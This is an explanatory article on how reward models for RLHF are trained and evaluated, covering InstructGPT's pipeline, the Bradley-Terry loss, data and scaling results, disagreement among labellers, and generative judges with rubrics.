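# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how their quality is checked

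## What a reward model does in RLHF

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a number, how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its score in place of human judgement while they train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The quality of the resulting language model depends a good deal on the quality of the score, so developers try to check a reward model before they rely on it.

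A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes text by repeatedly picking a token and appending it. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model writes in answer is the response. Together, the token probabilities determine the probability of a whole response, so a language model is a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Researchers call such a rule a policy in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things, receives a reward for each and shifts towards whatever earned more. Training a policy moves probability from some responses to others, and in RLHF the reward model's scores determine which responses become more likely.

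### One prompt through three stages

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a family of models built from the company's earlier language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of text from the internet, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. For example, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same sort, beginning "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a sensible guess about how a web page might continue, but it doesn't give the user the explanation they asked for.

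*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the remedy's three stages in detail. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same stages as the accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT appeared. The moon prompt serves here as an example of the thousands of prompts that went through them. The responses and scores below are made up for illustration, but the quantities of data are OpenAI's.

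Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A labeller, one of about 40 contractors, reads the moon prompt and writes the response a good assistant would give: some people flew to the moon in a rocket, walked around on it and brought home rocks. OpenAI gathered about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations like this and trained GPT-3 to give the demonstrations high probability. The resulting model answers the question instead of extending the list. But it has only learned to imitate, which is a crude way to learn quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this kind of training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

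The next step is to build the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the moon prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Suppose there are four responses. One tells the story in words a child knows, another is accurate but full of terms like "lunar module" and "orbital velocity", another is simple but has the astronauts landing on Mars, and the last digresses into the history of telescopes. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one the labeller preferred, so a ranking of four contains six pairs. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, so a single prompt could yield as many as 36 pairs.

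OpenAI then took a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number. It trained this model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number. This kind of network is called a scalar reward model. It might give the child's version 1.4 and the orbital-velocity version −0.3. Only the difference between the scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

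Reinforcement learning then uses this score to train the policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. The policy receives the moon prompt and writes a new response, very likely one that no person has ever read, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusts the policy to make responses that score better than expected more probable and those that score worse less probable. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. No labeller takes part in this stage, and its roughly 31,000 prompts carried no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 rounds of prompt, response and score for each policy, in about 500 batches of 512, and the policy changed a little after each batch.

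OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score to stop the policy from moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The calculation uses the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over many responses from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy would rarely produce. OpenAI multiplied the logarithm by 0.02, so if the moon response had become ten times as probable as it was at the start, it would lose about 0.05 from its score. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

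That second reason matters because most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between responses from the supervised models. During much of the third stage, the reward model therefore scored text from a policy other than the ones it was trained on. Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the new policy's responses and training a new reward model on them, and OpenAI did some of this.

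Labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Some of this improvement came from the demonstrations, so a comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only the supervised stage better measures what the reward model added. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time. According to OpenAI, the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into GPT-3's original training.

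### Why the scorer has to be learned

OpenAI could, in principle, have asked people to score the responses as the policy wrote them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) calls this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Language models also need a great many scores. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, which preceded InstructGPT, the policy wrote a million summaries and received a score for each, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released from the project holds 64,832 human comparisons, so the reward model scored roughly 15 summaries for every comparison a person had made. Using labellers instead of a reward model would also have meant stopping InstructGPT's training some 500 times per policy while people read 512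 responses each time. A trained reward model can also be reused, and OpenAI used the same one for policies of all three sizes it trained.

Another option is to write the reward as a program. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone has to define success as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what anybody wanted. Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries for ROUGE and for their reward model, and people judged those optimized for the reward model to be better.

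Two excellent answers to the moon prompt may have few words in common, and changing one word can make a true sentence false. Yet most people shown two explanations could say which they would rather read to a child. RLHF relies on people's ability to recognise a good response even when they can't specify what makes it good. Most of what InstructGPT's users asked for was of this kind. By the labellers' count, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, where automatic scores work tolerably well, made up about 18%.

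### From backflips to instructions

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made learning from human ratings, an old idea, work with large neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward formula. Labelling, fitting the reward model and training the policy ran at the same time. The team found that this steady supply of new comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

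OpenAI extended the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), with mixed results. The policies it trained to summarise were "smart copiers" that mostly lifted sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues later noted that the labellers in that project had preferred copied sentences and had often disagreed with the researchers about quality. The method had accurately reproduced the labellers' preferences, but these were not the preferences the researchers wanted.

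Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project put much of its effort into labelling. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour instead of by the summary, and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The models summarised Reddit posts, and people compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. Part of this difference is due to length, because the policies had learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training to length. InstructGPT then extended the procedure from summarisation to nearly anything a customer might type, and by January 2022 OpenAI had made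 the InstructGPT models the default in its paid programming interface.

The true reward is the quality that people actually want from a response, and a reward model only approximates it. The model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, made by particular labellers following particular instructions. For InstructGPT, labellers were told to put helpfulness first when they compared responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Even a reward model that reproduced the training labels perfectly would have missed part of what OpenAI later measured. Because the reward model is an approximation, a policy trained against it for too long can produce worse responses while its score keeps rising.

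### Other uses of a trained reward model

A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to the moon prompt, say 16, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change, but every request requires generating 16 times as many responses.

Developers can also sample and score responses once, in advance, using the reward model to filter training data. In this method, called rejection sampling, they generate many responses, keep only the high-scoring ones and fine-tune the policy on them. The rejection sampling chapter in Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, lists OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2 among the projects that used it.

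A reward model can supply training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no scorer in its training loop. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. To create these pairs, a developer can have the policy write two responses, score both with a reward model and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. This can produce as many pairs as the computing budget allows. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December 2026, Lambert (2026) describes current practice as repeated rounds of this kind. Each round produces new responses, a reward model or a language-model judge scores them, and the scored responses are used in DPO, PPO or rejection sampling.

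Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model's score to choose among versions of the supervised model, because it predicted human preferences better than the usual statistical measure of fit did. Two of them each spent an hour writing an introductory text to get plain GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the text with the higher average score from the reward model became the baseline in the paper.

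### Where reward models stand in late 2026

For some prompts, a program can score the response with a fixed check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether a piece of code passes its tests. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. Training with verifiable rewards keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with the check, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It is now a standard stage in building a language model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make a task verifiable wherever they can. A program gives the same score every time with almost no computation, whereas a learned reward model has errors that a policy can find and exploit.

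For the moon prompt, a program can check the number of sentences but not whether a six-year-old would follow them. For prompts like this, developers use reward models or ask a general language model to act as judge. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it applies one at a time. The two approaches overlap, since some reward models are language models that write out a judgement before they score.

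Published recipes combine these sources of reward. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, mixed verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on verifiable rewards first, then ran RLHF as a separate stage to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. DeepSeek-V4 has a reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

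This division of labour may come more from cost and caution than from necessity. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) replaced half of a set of mathematics prompts with everyday chat prompts and scored all responses with one reward model, without checking answers. The policy kept its gains in mathematics and made most of the available gains on open-ended tasks. The reward model in the main runs had only 8 billion parameters.

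## Training a reward model on human comparisons

A scalar reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the one they prefer, without scoring either. Training has to turn these choices into a function that gives a numerical score to any response, including responses that nobody has compared.

Developers could instead ask labellers to grade each response from 1 to 10 and train the network to predict the grade. But one labeller's 7 may be another's 5, and the same person's standard can change over an afternoon. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people often find it far easier to say which response they prefer than to give consistent grades. A comparison needs no common scale, because one person looks at both responses together. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*,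 cite evidence that individual scores can work better, but they used comparisons to build Skywork AI's family of open reward models because their labels came from both people and language models, and they saw no practical way to hold all the labels to one standard.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Lambert starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden strength, a positive number p. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Strengths must be positive but a network can output any number, so each strength is written as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives:

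P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeller would prefer the first response. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first score rises further above the second. If a reward model gives one explanation of the moon landing 1.2 and another 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose the first explanation 69% of the time.

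Training looks for the network parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the sum into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose the explanation that scored 1.2, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller chose the other one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair moves the scores, and it equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual label. That is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the less probable label moves the scores more than twice as strongly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning,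 describes this procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences.

The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently labellers choose one response over the other, which is different from how much better that response is. If 100 people compared the same two explanations and 69 chose the first, the loss would be lowest at a gap of log(69/31), or about 0.8. If 99 chose the first, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 4.6, even if the first was only very slightly better.

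Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the ranking nor the gap of 0.8, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because no preference pair contains responses to two different prompts. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, so a score of 1.2 for a moon explanation and 0.4 for a poem about autumn doesn't mean that the explanation is better. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions, however. Doubling them widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability to 0.83.

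### The network that produces the score

Developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. At every token, the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a new linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give the score.

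The reward model takes this hidden state from the last token, which is often a special end-of-text marker. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so each token's state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The last token's state can therefore reflect the prompt and the entire response.

During training, the same network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the loss depends on the difference between the two scores. Training usually updates the whole network, including the new layer. After training, the reward model can score a single response from the policy without a second response for comparison.

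Lambert also describes two related kinds of reward model that are trained on correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model estimates at every token how likely the response is to end in the right answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Both suit mathematics better than the moon prompt, which has no right answer to label.

### Rankings, margins and longer lists

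When labellers rank several responses to one prompt, the simplest approach is to split the ranking into pairs and shuffle these into the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this made InstructGPT's reward model overfit, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on it eight times in a single pass through the data. They instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training batch and averaged their losses. This also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting for more than a prompt with four.

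A ranking or a plain choice leaves out how much better one response is. Some labellers do record this, for example by rating responses from 1 to 5. Meta used the information in its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin m inside the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In Lambert's example, the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, so m is 3. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, adding the margin raises the loss from 0.37 to about 2.3, and the loss stays high until the gap between the scores is well above 3. The margin therefore pushes the scores further apart when the preference is clear than when it is slight. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements with scale.

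K-wise losses treat a ranking of K responses as one event. The Starling models, an early pair of open chat models, used a version built on the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that the labeller picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the first response is chosen first with probability 0.60. The second then beats the third with probability 0.67. The probability of the full ranking is the product, 0.40, and the loss is −log 0.40, or 0.92. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

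None of these changes has become standard. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models with 27 billion parameters, all based on Google's Gemma 2. Their own earlier model had the best average score across their benchmarks, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this result holds for one family of models. Still, it suggests that developers have more to gain from other choices, such as the data and the starting model.

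### Base model, data mixture and epochs

Published reward models differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which choice mattered. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models with the same code while varying the base model, the preference data and the training settings. They scored each model on their own test. Most of its questions require picking the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns about 25 points.

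They used two datasets. The Tulu mixture, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 270,000 pairs labelled by the language model GPT-4o. The Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the best average score for some of the combinations they tried.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised stage only | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
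| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

The smaller dataset gave the higher average in all three direct comparisons, but models trained on the two datasets had different strengths. The Llama 8B model scored 92 points for spotting off-topic responses when trained on Skywork data and 76 when trained on Tulu data. For spotting factual errors, it scored 63 with Skywork and 75 with Tulu. Combining the datasets raised the average for every base model, while using only part of either one lowered it.

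The base model's earlier training mattered about as much. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on next-token prediction, scored 64.9 on the combined data. Reward models built on the Allen Institute's fine-tuned versions of the same network scored 68.2 to 68.7, and one built on Meta's instruction-following version scored 72.8, a gain of about eight points with no change in size or preference data. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added only another 3.3 points, and a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model scored 72.2, slightly below the best 8-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large models, because Malik and colleagues tried fewer settings on them. Particular skills carried over too. Qwen's instruction models are strong at mathematics, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen beat the 70-billion-parameter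 ones on the mathematics questions.

Developers have usually trained reward models for only one epoch, or pass through the training data, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues compared one, two and three epochs in five configurations. Two epochs beat one in four of them, by 3.5, 2.9, 1.1 and 0.3 points. Two runs with the same listed settings differed by 0.9 points, so the two smaller gains could be chance. At the highest learning rate, where each update changes the network most, a second epoch lowered the score by 2.7 points. A third epoch never improved on the second. A second epoch is worth trying when the learning rate is low, but it matters less than the data or the base model.

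### More data and larger models

Projects since InstructGPT have used millions of pairs, and their results depend heavily on where the labels came from.

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They began with eight rounds of labelling. In each round, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger set, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. The team then trained a reward model on the larger set, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and used its mistakes to choose which kinds of pairs to label next. These rounds produced about a million pairs. The team processed the remaining pairs automatically, using trained reward models to choose which labels to keep and which to send back to the language models.

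In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not produce a better model than training on the small starting set. Adding checked pairs, however, kept raising scores. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that early version, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Human labelling helped most when the labellers had clear guidance and good tools. In one experiment, the starting reward model averaged 71.0 across benchmarks. Training it on pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. Giving the labellers a description of the task and what a good response needed raised it to 72.1. Letting them also use search engines and language-model assistants, under a strict protocol, raised it to 74.2. In a separate test, filtering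 by language models without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

The finished models all used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and larger ones did better. Those built on Qwen3 rose from an average of 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version reached 85.8, which is 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model of roughly the same size trained on the same data. However, Qwen was slightly ahead of Llama in the best small models that Malik and colleagues trained.

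Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, avoided hiring labellers by using votes on public forums. They formed 15 million pairs from answers on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The effect of scale depended on what they tested:

- On responses with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a fluent but irrelevant answer, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
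- On questions with a known answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved across the board, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test.
- On subjective preferences, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the last result to style. Early in training, the reward model had mostly learned to score longer answers higher, so it was right on 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. More data slowly corrected this, which lowered the model's score on tests whose labels favoured long answers. When they adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did outperform the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still gave no improvement on subjective tests. They suspect that the voters' preferences conflict with the test labellers' in other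 ways too.

Forum votes also work as a first stage of training, before human comparisons. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on forum votes and then on about 7,000 human comparisons reached 77% accuracy on a set of mathematics pairs, compared with 70% without the forum stage. The benefit was generally smaller when the human dataset was large.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much the chosen responses improve as reward models are trained on more comparisons. They labeled up to 300,000 pairs with a gold reward model, a large reward model standing in for the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and used each for best-of-n sampling, with the n that worked best for it. The improvement in gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This square root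 rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

Their explanation treats the quality of responses as random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the expected best of n draws grows only as the square root of log n. The exact formula remains uncertain because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well, but the results rule out anything close to steady growth. The curve also held when noise reversed a third of the labels. However, all the labels came from one model with a consistent ranking, whereas real labellers rank responses differently from one another.

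### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, which puts all responses to a prompt in one order for everyone. The scores also constrain the pairwise probabilities. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, the score gaps are 0.8 each, so the model implies that they prefer A to C 83% of the time. Four responses have six pairwise probabilities but only three independent score differences to match them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the general count as n(n−1)/2 probabilities and n−1 free scores, and notes that no set of scores can reproduce rock-paper-scissors.

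A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the labellers split two to one. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, for example accuracy in one and tone in another.

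*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of whether human comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds that people prefer A to B equal A's score minus B's, so the log-odds must add up to zero around any loop, such as A to B to C and back to A. Labellers who read some pairs more carefully than others will generally break this rule, and the fitted scores can then reverse the ranking that careful reading would give. Passing the test doesn't rule out bias, because a habit of choosing familiar formats can fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, and the reward model will then learn that habit.

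Disagreement also matters when there is a clear majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) considers an assistant that answers students' questions about college. Information about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families, matters a great deal to a minority of students and little to the rest. Each comparison counts equally, however much the answer matters to the person making it. The paper shows that preference learning then behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. A response that is mildly convenient for most students can therefore outscore one that is very valuable to a few.

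Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily reveal disagreement among labellers. An even split on one pair could come from labellers who are all indifferent or from two camps with firm, opposing views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of views among labellers, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

One reply is that Bradley-Terry only has to be a good approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the assumption fails, training still moves towards the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, with the most weight on the pairs that appear most often in the data. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held and 6.6 when it did not. The scores were about equally accurate in both cases.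 The model suits data where the chosen and rejected responses are produced independently, but Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may suit data poorly when someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

Sun and Shen (2024) go further in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, arguing that the probabilities needn't be right as long as better responses get higher scores. They propose training an ordinary yes-or-no classifier instead, which is also meant to preserve the order. Their argument is good for best-of-n sampling, where only the top response matters, but weaker for PPO, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order. They also assume that there is one correct order, which may not be true when annotators disagree.

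Other proposals change what the model predicts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution, and shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case where the score difference follows one particular bell-shaped curve. *Distributional Preference Learning* also predicts a spread of scores, which distinguishes a response that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre. Mixture methods model several groups of labellers, each with its own preferences. Nash learning from human feedback drops the score and treats training as a two-player game. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy.

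Plain Bradley-Terry training is still the usual choice, and the results of Liu and colleagues show how much it can improve with better data. But most of their benchmarks mark one response in each comparison as correct, so a developer can't tell from a high score whether the reward model reflects minority preferences.

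## Reward models that write a judgement before scoring

A scalar reward model outputs a number without giving reasons. A generative reward model, also called a judge, is a language model that writes an assessment of a response, from which a short program extracts a score or a choice. Before giving a verdict, it can work through a calculation, check a claim or list the response's faults, and developers can read what it wrote.

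### What the judge reads and writes

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the full prompts for a family of judges they trained at Meta. The prompt for comparing two responses contains the user's question, the responses labelled A and B, and instructions for the judge. The judge must set out its criteria for a good answer, compare the responses against them and, where it helps, write its own reference answer. It must also ignore the order and length of the responses, and finish with the letter of the better one between two fixed markers.

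For the moon prompt, a judge might write that a six-year-old needs familiar words, that response A uses them, and that response B relies on "orbital velocity" without explaining it. It would then put an A between the markers. The program keeps the letter and discards the reasoning, which in J1 is usually about 500 tokens long.

A pairwise judge compares two responses, while a pointwise judge scores each response on its own. J1's pointwise version describes an ideal answer, then gives the response a score from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place. Pointwise scoring suits reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every response. With a pairwise judge, developers need an extra step to get these scores, such as comparing each response with several others and counting its wins.

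### Prompted judges, trained judges and rubrics

The easiest way to get a judge is to give these instructions to an existing language model. This requires no preference data, and the developer can switch to a stronger model whenever one comes out. But a model that answers questions well may still judge badly. On a test where each pair had one right and one wrong response, the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B picked the right one in only 54.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

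Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. They need examples where they already know the better response, and they reward the model for identifying it.

Another option is to give the judge a rubric written for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer. Each item has a title, a description and a weight, and belongs to one of four categories. Essential items are facts or safety checks that a response must include to be valid. Important items cover reasoning and completeness, optional items cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes.

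A rubric for the moon prompt might look like this, with weights made up for illustration:

- Essential (5): explains that people flew to the moon and came back.
- Important (3): uses words that a six-year-old knows.
- Optional (1): includes a vivid detail, such as the moon rocks.
- Pitfall (2): avoids suggesting that people now live on the moon.

The judge decides whether the response meets each item, and a program combines the decisions. If the score is the share of the total weight that a response earns, an accurate response full of technical terms and with no vivid detail gets 7 out of 11, or 0.64. A simple response that has the astronauts landing on Mars gets 5 out of 11, despite failing the essential item. A developer who wants to deny such a response any credit would have to set the score to zero whenever a response fails an essential item.

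Rubrics can also supplement a verifiable reward. Tests show whether code works, but not whether the agent that wrote it worked sensibly. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to help choose which runs of a coding agent to use for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned agent did better on unseen tasks, and the judge didn't need expert programming ability. Designing the rubrics was still largely manual.

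When a reward model writes a judgement before scoring, its criteria can come from people, from another model or from the reward model itself, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). *RM-R1* (2025), for example, introduced a family of trained reward models that write their own rubrics before applying them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested how much the criteria matter by having the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 judge answers to difficult chat questions. It was right 59.1% of the time with no stated criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself, and 68.0% with criteria written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep those that led to the right verdict. The filtering used the known answers, so the last figure shows how much good criteria could help, but a developer couldn't expect to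 match it on new prompts.

### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

J1 turns judging into a task with a verifiable reward. To do this, Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 pairs of responses in which they already knew the better one, without human labelling. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one that reached a wrong answer. The other 17,000 prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and mostly had no single right answer. For each of these, a language model wrote an altered version of the user's request and then responded to that version. This response is fluent but answers a slightly different question, so it should be worse than a response to the original request.

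Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike PPO, doesn't use a value model. The judge writes five judgements of the same pair. Each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If three of the five are correct, the average is 0.6, so training makes the three correct judgements more probable and the two incorrect ones less probable. If all five are correct, every reward equals the average, so the judge learns nothing from the pair.

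The reward depends only on the verdict, so the judge can use any reasoning that leads to a correct one. During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write reference answers and recheck whether responses were correct. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts or a reward for correct formatting did not consistently improve results.

The same pairs can train a pointwise judge, even though the responses have no scores. The judge scores the two responses separately, and both judgements receive a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score.

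The table compares J1 with the Llama models it started from. Figures are percentages of correct verdicts, and JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the judge gets it right with the responses in both orders.

| Test | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mixed skills) | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| JudgeBench (hard pairs) | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
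| PPE Correctness (one response is right) | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter judge became much better at identifying correct responses but barely better at predicting which response people would vote for. This makes sense because its training pairs contained planted flaws and wrong answers instead of human choices.

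Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with DPO. Averaged over the two PPE tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.8, EvalPlanner 67.9 and J1 69.6, so DPO had already produced a little over half of J1's gain over Llama.

### Order effects and repeated judgements

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. On PPE Correctness, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama reversed its choice on 44% of the pairs, even though its accuracy was similar in the two orders (54.7% and 54.1%). It was right in both orders on only 30% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing independently each time.

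A judge told to ignore the order of two responses may still change its choice when they are swapped. J1's prompt contains that instruction, and its training data included every pair in both orders, yet the 8-billion-parameter version reversed its choice on 37% of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues then gave the judge a reward of 1 only if it was right in both orders, which reduced reversals to 29%. The 70-billion-parameter judge, trained without that change, reversed its choice on 22% of pairs.

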